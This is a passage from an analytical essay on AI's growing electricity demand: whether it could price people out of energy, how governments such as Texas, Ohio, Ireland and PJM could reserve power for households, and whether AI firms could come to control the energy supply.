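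In the most extreme version of the argument, AI systems act for themselves and nobody owns them. Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to gain at first, because AI systems would mostly need things like silicon that people have little use for. But the cost of making another AI keeps falling, while raising a child takes about as much food and space as ever. As AI systems multiply, they outbid people for land and energy.

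The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, if many people decided they couldn't afford children. The number of American horses fell in a similar way. Farmers kept many of their old animals after buying tractors, and even in the peak years slaughterhouses took less than half of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. This version of the argument assumes that AI systems buy resources instead of seizing them.

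*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a harsher outcome, in which covering farmland with solar panels to power machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Solar developers can already outbid farmers for some fields. But panels that generate 700 megawatt-hours per hectare each year could supply all the world's electricity from about 41 million hectares, less than 3% of global cropland. Energy demand would have to be many times higher before panels seriously threatened the food supply.

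Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argues that income goes to whatever is scarce, which need not be land or energy. In his model, AI solves a fraction *z* of the problems it attempts, and each solution is worth 1. Turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt costs C. If C is less than *z*, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until computing is scarce, and its price settles at

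*r* = *z* − C

With *z* at 0.8 and C at 0.3, computing costs 0.5 per task, so human time is valuable because it saves computing. If C is 0.9, nobody creates new tasks, and the price of computing falls to zero once there is more of it than the existing tasks need. People who know less than the AI then lose their jobs.

Garicano concludes that machines will displace people, as they did horses, only if AI can work without people, there is more computing power than tasks to use it on, and new tasks are too expensive to create. If every task still needs a person, for judgement or legal responsibility, people keep their jobs. He gives the example of radiologists, whose pay is at record levels although AI has beaten them on some tests since 2017.

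But his model leaves out energy, and it implies only that wages stay above zero, which could mean a cent an hour. How workers fare also depends on why computing is scarce. If good chips are hard to make, AI is expensive while energy may stay cheap, and workers do well. But if expensive energy is the reason, workers' energy bills rise along with their wages.

### When an hour's work cannot buy the worker's energy

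How far wages would have to fall to price people out of energy depends partly on how much energy they need. In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues estimated the least energy that could give everyone a decent life in 2050. They added up the energy required to provide food, health care, heating and other needs with the most efficient technology available. In their scenario, each person has 15 square metres of living space and travels 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres a year, and a household of four shares a fridge-freezer and a laptop.

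The average came to 15.3 gigajoules (GJ) of final energy per person a year, or 4,250 kWh. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that is

4,250 kWh ÷ 2,000 hours ≈ 2.1 kWh per hour worked

The wage that machines leave to people would be just short of this if total labour grew fiftyfold on a fixed energy supply.

The cost of AI gives another way to find the threshold. Suppose AI can do an hour of someone's work using *e* kWh of energy and hardware that rents for *h* dollars, and that anyone can hire as much of it as they like. If energy costs *p* dollars per kWh, no employer will pay a person more than *h* + *p* × *e*. The worker's own energy costs 2.1 × *p*. The wage is too low to cover it when

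*h* + *p* × *e* < 2.1 × *p*, or *p* > *h* ÷ (2.1 − *e*)

An Nvidia H100 rents for about $2.50 an hour and uses 1.4 kWh in that time. The electricity costs about 12 cents, which leaves $2.38 for hardware and everything else. The table assumes that one such chip could do a person's job, which today's AI generally can't. It shows what happens if hardware costs and energy use each fall to a tenth of current levels.

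| AI's energy per hour of work | Hardware cost per hour | Energy price at which the wage falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 kWh | $2.38 | $3.40 per kWh |
| 0.14 kWh | $2.38 | $1.21 per kWh |
| 1.4 kWh | $0.24 | $0.34 per kWh |
| 0.14 kWh | $0.24 | $0.12 per kWh |
| 2.1 kWh or more | Any | Never |

At present hardware costs, energy would have to cost about 19 times the 18 cents per kilowatt-hour that American households pay before workers were priced out. In the fourth row, today's household price is already too high for them. The cost of hardware therefore protects workers, as Smith argued.

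That protection could disappear quickly. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But it measured this on tests of mathematics, science and games, and new abilities tend to be expensive at first. Prices would also fall more slowly if demand for chips grew faster than factories could increase production.

The calculation leaves out several things that would make matters worse for workers:

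- Many workers support children or retired relatives. With one dependant, a worker needs 4.2 kWh for each hour of work.
- People pay for much besides energy, including land. The 15.3 GJ also excludes the energy in food itself.
- Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume very efficient technology and modest consumption. Relaxing either assumption raises the average to 24 or 26 GJ, and relaxing both raises it to 40 GJ, or 5.6 kWh per hour worked. People in the countries that use the most energy consume over 200 GJ each, or about 28 kWh per hour worked.

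Other omissions make the calculation too pessimistic. An AI that builds houses or cares for patients needs a robot body, which adds to both *h* and *e*. Some customers will pay extra for a human musician or nurse. Cheap machine labour could also lower the price of energy, for example by making solar panels and power lines cheaper to build.

### Income without wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but still make most people much better off. They argue that people earn money from investments as well as wages. All three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in a hopeful answer. But their reasoning is sound as long as people own something that gains value when wages fall.

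Owning a source of energy would protect people most directly. Running at an average of a fifth of their rated output, 2.4 kilowatts of solar panels would generate about 4,200 kWh a year, close to what one person needs for a decent life. Their owner would still need storage and a way to trade electricity for food and other goods, but higher energy prices would make her richer.

But many people own almost nothing, and those who have assets may sell them. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI systems to offer high prices for scarce resources, and people may be too impatient to refuse. A family that sold its solar panels to pay off debts would have no protection when energy prices rose later.

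People without property could receive transfers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a tax on income from a fixed resource doesn't reduce the supply, because the resource exists whether or not its owner pays tax. In principle, governments could use the money to compensate every worker who loses from automation.

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' figures suggest how large the tax would have to be. A decent life for everyone in 2050 would take 149 EJ a year, about 35% of the 430 EJ people use now. If scarcity, not production costs, set the price of energy, a 35% tax on owners' earnings from energy would let everyone buy that amount. The rate would be the same at any price, because the tax revenue and the cost of the energy would rise together. With less efficient technology and higher consumption, a decent life for all would take just under 400 EJ, which leaves very little for machines unless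 supply grows.

Smith expects governments to act before people starve, either by taxing AI's owners or by reserving energy by law. He gives two examples of markets sending resources to rich buyers far away while local people went without enough. Farms take most of the water from the Colorado River, sometimes leaving households short, and cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. India's colonial government did not answer to the people who were starving. Governments would be more likely to protect people from AI's demand if those people could still vote them out.

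More energy would help too, but the supply would have to grow as fast as the total amount of labour, including the work machines do. If supply doubled while labour grew tenfold, an hour's work would buy a fifth as much energy as before. In a later talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek calls "post-scarcity" a misnomer because even cheap resources have prices.

People can also be priced out of energy while the world as a whole has plenty. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues compared their minimum for a decent life with what 119 countries consumed in 2011. About 100 countries used more than the minimum, some many times more, and the rest, all poor, used less.

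## How could energy be reserved for human needs?

In June 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in Kirkcaldy, Scotland, that AI would "fairly soon" be able to do more than the power supply allows. Companies and governments would then face "very big social choices", according to The Next Web's *Bank of England governor warns AI may need to be rationed*. He asked whether people would want more breakthroughs in health or in drone technology for the war in Ukraine. The head of a large AI firm, whom he did not name, had recently raised the problem with him.

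Both of Bailey's examples are uses of AI, and controlling the electricity supply is a poor way to choose between them. A grid operator can measure how much power a data centre draws, but the same building may be running drug research and generating videos at once. A government that wants more medical research could buy computing time for it instead. Protecting homes' electricity supply from data centres' demand is easier, because homes and data centres have separate meters. Governments can charge data centres more, make them add supply, cut their power first in a shortage or refuse to connect them. They can also guarantee each person some energy.

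### Charging data centres separately

Utilities sort their customers into classes, such as homes and factories, and regulators approve a tariff for each class. A separate class for data centres lets a utility charge them for the lines and substations it builds to serve them. Without one, the utility's other customers may have to pay for a substation built for a data centre that never opens.

In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff for data centres served by AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus. New data centres larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Developers had asked the utility for about 30 GW, and under the new terms they kept only about 13 GW of those requests. The tariff clearly discouraged speculative projects, but the drop in requests doesn't show how much it saved households.

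Texas passed a similar law, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. According to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project* (2026), applicants must prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. Under a draft rule, a developer who withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of what remained of its deposit. The rest would benefit other customers. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) predicted that the regulator might allow larger refunds after objections from legislators and others. Larger refunds would clear the queue faster but make speculative requests cheap again.

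A tariff that covers only wires leaves out the rise in capacity prices, which affects everyone on the grid. PJM's monitor attributes about $6.3 billion of the 2028/29 auction to data centres, which account for 21.5 GW of the forecast peak. If they paid all of it, the cost would be

$6.3 billion ÷ 21.5 GW ≈ $293 million per GW

or 3.4% of the $8.5 billion a year that a 1 GW site costs to own and run. Data centres could afford that. But many of them don't exist yet, so a regulator would have to collect the money from developers before their sites opened.

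*DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that seven utility companies in PJM's area, including Dominion and Exelon, have promised to protect other customers by signing the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The US Department of Energy cited the pledge in October 2026 when it argued that large users must fund the generation they require. PJM cannot enforce this itself because, according to its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), it has no authority to divide retail costs among individual data centres. The letter adds that "state action will be essential". PJM's 13 states and the District of Columbia could therefore end up with 14 different sets of rules.

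### Making data centres add supply

*ANATOMY OF A DELAY*, by mestes, recounts that on 16 January 2026 the White House and 13 governors asked PJM to hold an emergency auction by September. Only new capacity would qualify, and it would get 15 years of guaranteed revenue. Data centres would pay the full cost.

PJM proposed an auction in July to cover its 6,831 MW shortfall. It would pay each successful bidder the price it bid, up to an average of $555 per megawatt-day across all bidders. At that price, 1 GW of new capacity costs $203 million a year, or 2.4% of a 1 GW data centre's yearly cost. Energy News Beat calculates in *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* that the full 6,831 MW would cost at most $1.38 billion a year, before subtracting what the new plants would earn in PJM's regular auctions.

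Under the proposal, PJM would divide the cost among utility areas and then among the companies that sell electricity there, rather than charge data centres directly. Those companies could pass the cost on to households. On 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity and transmission between states, suspended the plan until 28 February 2027. According to The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, FERC accepted the price cap and the 15-year commitments but was concerned that PJM's way of dividing the cost missed data centres that were already in the baseline forecast.

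The auction may also be tiny. After utilities lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, analysts at the bank Jefferies said PJM might buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The first forecasts may have been inflated, but utilities also have a reason to keep the new ones low, because FERC and the Department of Energy want recent forecasts to determine who pays. If the new forecasts are too low, PJM will still be short of power plants in 2028.

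Even the full auction would do little for households before 2030, because winning projects have until the year that starts in June 2032 to begin operating. It might also favour the richest companies. Data centres that sign private contracts with new power plants reduce the amount PJM has to buy. The newsletter Electron Economics argues that the companies with the most money will sign these contracts, while everyone else pays for what PJM still has to buy.

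In Ireland, a new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the grid capacity it requests, under a policy that the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, adopted in December 2025. After a transition period of about six years, it must also cover at least 80% of its yearly consumption with new renewable generation in Ireland. Few if any data centres can have opened under these terms yet, so their effect on bills is unknown. The policy deals with the shortage of power plants better than with a shortage of fuel, because if developers meet it with gas generators, they will compete with Irish homes for imported gas.

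### Cutting data centres off first

When a grid runs dangerously short of power, its operator orders utilities to disconnect some customers, usually one district at a time. A government can instead require that data centres be disconnected before homes. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 requires new large electricity users to accept being cut off in an emergency.

PJM proposed something similar in July. Its plan would have required new large users to bring enough capacity of their own or accept power cuts. In a shortage, PJM would have cut their power before calling on the customers it pays to use less. On 9 October, FERC rejected this part of the plan because it would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and seemed to discriminate against large users, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. FERC did let PJM set up a registry of users that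 draw 50 MW or more.

Four days later, unusually warm weather and planned maintenance left PJM short of capacity, and a federal emergency order took effect, letting PJM use customers' backup generators as a last resort. But Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* explains that PJM still had no authority to disconnect data centres before homes, hospitals or schools. FERC commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and urged state regulators to write the rules.

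States have a weak incentive to cut power to data centres before households. If Virginia does so, the spare power also helps households in Ohio and New Jersey, which share its grid. A state that promises data centres uninterrupted power may attract more of them, while its neighbours share the risk of blackouts. The problem is smaller in Texas because most of the state has its own grid.

Brief power cuts would cost a data centre little. At $1.79 per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site earns about $1.45 million an hour. If it shut down for 22 hours a year, as Epoch AI considered, it would lose $32 million in revenue. Reserving 1 GW of capacity for it at PJM's latest auction price costs $119 million. A data centre that could avoid that charge by accepting the cuts would save money.

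Cutting power to data centres could still hurt people. Hospitals and emergency services use cloud computing, so a rule has to exempt some sites or make operators move essential work elsewhere. A large data centre that disconnects suddenly can also disturb the grid, so it needs to reduce its load gradually or switch to batteries. Switching to diesel generators would expose neighbours to exhaust. Households may also have to pay for the cuts. PJM's rejected plan included compensation for data centres and left states to decide who would fund it. A fuel shortage like the one in 2026 can also last for months, far longer than 22 hours.

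Another option is to let developers volunteer for "non-firm" service, which the grid operator can interrupt. In June 2026, FERC said that grid operators appeared to lack adequate rules for connecting large users. PJM responded on 16 November with a plan that includes non-firm service, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM also wants to study new data centres and power plants together in a single 12-month process. It asked FERC to let the new services start in March 2027, but it expects to open the first round of joint studies in November 2027.

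### Pausing new sites

On 3 August 2026, Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered the state's regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had audited every project in the queue. Large users had asked for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Developers had to report their expected power and water use, their tax breaks and their owners. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres too.

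The pause worked well for getting information. Earlier in the year, the utility regulator had asked 377 data centre companies about their water and power use, and 28 replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. When the state threatened to refuse projects a connection, 95% responded. But by 3 December, only six of more than 400 projects had said they were open to publishing their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

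The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had finished its audit. In early December, ERCOT planned to complete the audit by the 10th and present it to regulators on the 17th. But the pause may return. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election and takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised to block all new data centre approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect Texans. She wants those laws to make data centres pay for the electrical infrastructure they need, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026).

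A moratorium on new data-center permits would leave many projects untouched. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* reports that the research firm Modo Energy counts 25 GW under construction in Texas and another 4.6 GW with permits. Together they equal about a third of the state's record demand. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

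Something similar happened in Ireland, where the grid operator in effect stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin from 2021. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 21% in 2023, because sites that already had connections kept adding servers. A pause on new sites can prevent growth several years later, but it does little to limit demand in the meantime.

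Developers and the towns that expected tax revenue from them bear most of the cost of a pause. Representatives of Oracle, which runs the large AI campus in Abilene, Texas, have said the city will collect about $30 million a year from the campus. Households benefit only if the state uses the time to build power plants or write better rules. If it does neither, it will face the same queue of projects when the pause ends.

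### Guaranteeing people some energy

Restrictions on data centres don't help a family that can't afford electricity for reasons unrelated to data centres, such as a lost job. A government could give people money for energy, or guarantee them a fixed amount of it. If prices rise, a fixed payment buys less energy. Suppose a household uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs $162 at 18 cents each. The table compares a monthly payment of $162 with an allowance of 900 kilowatt-hours that the household can sell if it doesn't use them.

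| Price per kilowatt-hour | Cost of 900 kWh without help | What $162 buys | Income from using 800 kWh and selling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.18 | $162 | 900 kWh | $18 |
| $0.50 | $450 | 324 kWh | $50 |
| $1.79 | $1,611 | 91 kWh | $179 |

The last row uses the electricity price at which an Nvidia H100 earns just enough to pay for its power. At that price, the cash payment is almost useless, while the family with the allowance can keep its lights on and sell some power to a data centre for a good price. This partly answers the case against rationing, because anyone with a valuable use for AI can still buy electricity from people who have an allowance. To stop desperate families from selling years of energy at once, the law could let them sell only the current month's allowance.

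Governments have tried simpler versions. Since 2003, South Africa has offered poor households on the grid 50 free kilowatt-hours a month. In 2023, the Netherlands capped the price of each household's first 2,900 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 40 euro cents each and paid suppliers the difference. Governments adopted these policies because of poverty or high fuel prices, not AI.

A small electricity allowance would be affordable even worldwide. Giving every household 50 kilowatt-hours a month would take 1,200 TWh a year, about 4% of the world's electricity, assuming 8 billion people in households of four. That is somewhat more than the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. But a decent life requires far more than 50 kilowatt-hours a month, and if energy prices soared, a larger allowance would become so expensive that governments would need to tax the owners of energy or AI to fund it.

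A free electricity allowance also can't supply power that the grid doesn't have. South Africa had rolling blackouts on most days of 2023, and households with free electricity lost power along with everyone else. People would need both the allowance and a rule that keeps their homes connected when supplies run short.

### The case against rationing

Rationing could waste valuable uses of AI. If a 1 GW site earns $1.79 per kilowatt-hour and needs $1.20 to break even, it earns about $4 billion a year more than it costs. A ban would lose that $4 billion and whatever the site's customers gain beyond what they pay. Charging the site for its effect on capacity prices would cost it about $293 million, and it could still open. The $4 billion depends on renting out chips at $2.50 an hour, and at $1.50 the site would lose money. Stopping a data centre wastes little if it can't make a profit after paying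 for the costs it imposes on others.

Charging data centres more is better than banning them when the money can buy new supply or compensate people whose bills rise. It works less well when supply can't grow in time. The US grid operator PJM paid the maximum price in its last capacity auction and still didn't get enough supply. Until new plants open, a rule that cuts power to data centres first during shortages would protect homes better than a higher charge, and data centres could still run for nearly all of the year.

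Strict rules may also drive data centres abroad. If a data centre leaves Virginia for a place with spare power, Virginia's households benefit, although the state loses tax revenue. The danger is that it moves somewhere with an even weaker grid and fewer protections, such as the parts of Latin America and Africa where the IEA already sees competition for scarce power.

The move to private gas plants is a more immediate problem. The Texas pause exempted data centres that didn't need the grid, and Kern reports that the projects going ahead are those with their own power and a committed customer. Chevron, for example, is building a plant for Microsoft with no grid connection. These sites leave grid capacity for others, but they use gas and turbines that utilities also need. A government that restricts only grid connections may therefore lower one part of a household's bill and raise another.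 Charging for the fuel, or applying the same rules to large private plants, would close this loophole.

Rationing may also be hard to maintain if the owners of AI gain political influence, though the Texas election is some evidence against this. Elon Musk, whose companies build data centres, supported Abbott, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Hinojosa campaigned heavily on restricting data centres and won. A majority of the state senate has since backed a bill that would set rules for data centres' water use, grid connections and tax breaks from September 2027.

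But even popular restrictions can be easy to undo. Governor Abbott's pause in Texas ended with a notice from his office, and the environmental agency went back to work. The first data centre permit that Texas issued after the pause appears to have gone to Musk's company SpaceX, for a $24 billion project, though that doesn't show that Musk's support for Abbott had anything to do with it. Ohio's tariff should be harder to undo, because developers have to commit to years of payments before they get power.

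## Could the owners of AI gain control of the energy supply?

Rules that put households first protect them less if AI companies control the power plants. Control means deciding who else gets the energy, or on what terms, so heavy use alone doesn't give a company control. AI companies could get closer to it by signing long contracts for existing plants, generating their own power, buying the firms that develop new plants, or influencing the officials who write the rules.

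### Long contracts for existing plants

Talen Energy, which sells power from its own plants, owns most of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 2024 it sold Amazon a 960 MW data centre campus with a direct connection to the reactors. Later that year FERC, the federal regulator, refused to let more of the plant's power go straight to the campus, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*.

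Talen and Amazon then reworked the deal. Amazon agreed to buy 1,920 MW, and the existing 300 MW direct arrangement would move to the "front of the meter". That move does not need FERC's approval, according to Utility Dive. The plant's power now goes onto the public grid, and Amazon draws from the grid like any other customer. The contract runs until 2042, according to BIC Magazine's *Talen Energy expands nuclear energy relationship with Amazon*. By mid-2026 the growing deliveries were adding to Talen's earnings, according to MarketBeat's *Talen Energy Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

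At full size, the contract covers about 87% of Talen's 2.2 GW of nuclear capacity, but it doesn't let Amazon withhold that power from Pennsylvania's homes in an emergency. When a grid runs short, the operator decides whom to disconnect, regardless of who has contracted to buy the power. A private line from the reactor would have given Amazon a stronger physical claim, so FERC's refusal mattered even though Amazon ended up with more electricity.

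A contract for an existing plant also helps other customers much less than a contract for a new one. Suppose a grid has 100 units of firm capacity, its customers need 95, and a new data centre needs another 10.

| The data centre signs for | Supply | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units from an existing plant | 100 | 105 | 5 short |
| 10 units from a new plant | 110 | 105 | 5 spare |

The data centre's demand causes the shortage in the top row, and the shortage would be the same without a contract. The contract changes who pays for it, because the data centre has a fixed price for years while everyone else competes for the other 90 units.

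Power deals often combine existing and new capacity. In October 2026, Google and Constellation, the largest nuclear company in the United States, announced that Google would buy 890 MW of new capacity from upgrades at 11 reactors and 2,700 MW from plants that already run. A week earlier, Constellation and Amazon had announced a 690 MW contract at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, of which 190 MW is new, so about a quarter of the power in each deal is additional. By contrast, Google's agreement for a solar and battery project in Arkansas is all new capacity. *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the project should bring the regional grid 2.5 GW of generation by 2029. Solar panels, however, provide much less firm capacity per gigawatt than reactors.

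Constellation says Amazon's commitment will help it renew the Calvert Cliffs licence for another 20 years, so the deal might also keep the existing reactors open. But PJM's capacity price is at its cap, so few working reactors in its region seem likely to close soon.

Existing plants are also cheaper than new ones. Constellation (2026) said it would pay $715 million for a 609 MW gas plant in Rhode Island, or about $1,170 per kilowatt. A new gas plant can cost $3,000 per kilowatt and takes years to build. As long as these differences last, a company that needs power quickly has good reason to take over existing supply, unless regulators make it add new plants.

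### Private power plants

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, went furthest in generating its own power. The grid could not supply its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis quickly enough, so it installed gas turbines on trailers across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 the site had 69 turbines and about 1,775 MW of capacity, which rivals the state's largest power plants, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

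The plant grew quickly while the legal process that might have stopped it was still under way. When the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April for running the turbines without air permits, it counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW. Three months later, state regulators counted more than twice as many. xAI had done something similar at its first Memphis site, where it ran up to 35 turbines, then removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that xAI has since made plans to replace the unpermitted Southaven turbines with a larger, permitted plant.

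A behind-the-meter plant gives its owner full control over the plant's electricity but none over other people's. In a shortage, a grid operator can't send that electricity to homes unless the site has a suitable connection. People living nearby are also exposed to the plant's exhaust. The NAACP estimates in its complaint that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog.

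### Buying energy developers

Google moved from buying power to owning a company that builds power plants. Its purchase of Intersect Power for $4.75 billion plus debt was the first acquisition of a major renewable developer by a big technology company, according to pv magazine's *Google acquires Intersect Power for nearly $5 billion* (2026). Intersect had 2.2 GW of solar and expected to have about 10.8 GW of capacity running or in development by 2028.

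Google's purchase of Intersect left out the company's operating plants in Texas and everything it owned in California, as Verdict's *Alphabet to acquire Intersect for $4.75bn in AI push* explains. When the sale closed in March 2026, the previous investors moved the grid-connected business into a separate company, IPX Power, according to PV Tech's *Google finalises Intersect acquisition to bring data centre power in-house* (2026). Google mostly bought unfinished projects and a team that could complete them, so it took little existing supply from anyone.

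The new projects add to the total. One in Haskell County, Texas, puts 640 MW of solar panels and a large battery beside a data centre. Another, the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle, will have more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*).

But a developer also holds land, places in the queue to connect to the grid, and orders for equipment. Intersect had reserved 2.4 GW of solar panels and 15.3 GWh of Tesla batteries. A factory that might have bought Intersect's next project now has to find another seller. That is fairly easy in solar, where many companies compete, but it would be much harder if AI companies bought up the production of gas turbines.

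### Influence over regulators and subsidies

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would not need air permits. The regulator considered them "mobile" because they sat on trailers, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than a year. It later let some run for another five months because the permanent turbines were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

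The US Department of Justice then joined the case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the lawsuit threatened national security because the armed forces use versions of xAI's Grok model for intelligence and targeting. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October and wrote that she did not consider those concerns relevant. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, ruling that the plant is not a mobile source and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

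The turbines could keep running in the meantime. In early November the court had yet to decide whether to order a halt, as The Vanguard USA notes. A fine alone might not have deterred xAI. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, a year would cost

27 × $124,426 × 365 ≈ $1.2 billion

The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, 495 MW could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year. An owner with chips ready to run could therefore lose more by waiting for permits than by paying the maximum fine.

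Mississippi wanted a $20 billion investment and the Pentagon wanted Grok, so the state and federal governments each had their own reasons to help xAI. The case doesn't show that xAI paid for favourable treatment. Influence that comes from having something governments want may last longer than influence from a campaign donation, because it grows as governments come to rely on AI.

The US Department of Energy has also conditionally committed to lend Constellation up to $5 billion for reactor upgrades, although the company's chief executive describes its approach as "all with private investment". If a private lender would charge two percentage points more, borrowing the full amount would save Constellation $100 million a year in interest. Some of that saving could reach Google and Amazon through lower contract prices, but the upgrades would also add power to a grid that needs it.

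### Are regulated electricity prices a subsidy to AI?

Litowitz and colleagues argue that the whole AI industry benefits from a hidden subsidy. American industrial customers pay about 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a price that reflects a century of public regulation and investment. AI companies buy electricity at that price and sell tokens at whatever the market will pay. If AI used 326 TWh in the United States in 2028, the top of the range the paper cites, its electricity bill would be

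326 billion kWh × $0.07 ≈ $23 billion

According to the paper, this will probably be a small fraction of AI revenue, and AI shareholders receive a subsidy from electricity customers and the environment.

The gap between the price of electricity and the price of tokens can't show this. A bakery also buys regulated electricity and sells bread at market prices. What matters is whether the customer pays less than it costs to serve it:

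subsidy = (cost of supplying a kilowatt-hour − price paid) × kilowatt-hours used

The best direct evidence comes from Virginia, where the state legislature's research commission found in 2024 that data centres were paying their full cost of service. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites this finding and the commission's warning that the plants and lines needed for growing demand, along with higher energy prices, could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill. Even if data centres pay the average cost of today's grid, other customers can still end up sharing the higher cost of expanding it.

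Higher electricity bills do not always subsidize AI, because most of the extra money from PJM's higher capacity prices goes to power plant owners. AI shareholders gain from it only if they also own plants.

The environmental part of the argument is stronger. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If each tonne does $50 of damage, a data centre that pays nothing for its emissions avoids a cost of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Households that use gas power avoid the same cost, so this subsidises polluting electricity in general and not AI in particular.

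Even if data centres do get subsidised electricity, the subsidy would explain little of AI's growth. Suppose a 1 GW data centre that uses 7.1 TWh a year pays 3 cents too little for each kilowatt-hour. The subsidy would be $213 million a year, or 2.5% of the site's yearly cost. At the same rate, the subsidy on 326 TWh would be almost $10 billion a year, which is a lot for other customers to cover but too little to determine whether the industry expands.

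### Governments that direct energy to AI

A government can take control of energy for AI more easily than a company can, because it may already own the power plants or decide who connects to the grid. Abu Dhabi is planning a 5 GW data centre campus, according to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025). Running at full power all year, the campus would use 44 TWh, roughly a quarter of the electricity the United Arab Emirates (UAE) now generates each year.

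The UAE has fuel, sunlight and money, but it needs American chips. In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that could let it import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. If each chip uses about 2 kW including cooling, a year's imports would use 1 GW, so filling the 5 GW campus would take five years. The UAE is trading energy for computing, at a rate the US government controls through export licences.

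China has used electricity prices to influence which chips its companies buy. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that local governments in provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The discount partly made up for the extra electricity these chips need to do the same work.

Singapore used its control to limit AI. It stopped approving data centres in 2019 and now allows them only under strict efficiency rules. Because so little capacity is available, its government largely decides which companies can build there. A government could use the same powers to protect households' electricity supply, or to leave them short of electricity for the sake of a national AI project.

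### How concentrated is the supply?

American power plants have many owners. Constellation describes itself as the largest private-sector power producer in the world, and its 55 GW is about 4.4% of the 1,250 GW of generating capacity in the United States. The AI companies have much less, about 25 GW or 2%, counting the Amazon and Google deals above, all 10.8 GW that Intersect expected, xAI's turbines, OpenAI's gas engines in Texas and a 1.2 GW solar project that Amazon bought in January 2026. Ordinary wind and solar contracts would raise that share by a few percentage points, but they give the buyer little control.

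Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares in percent:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

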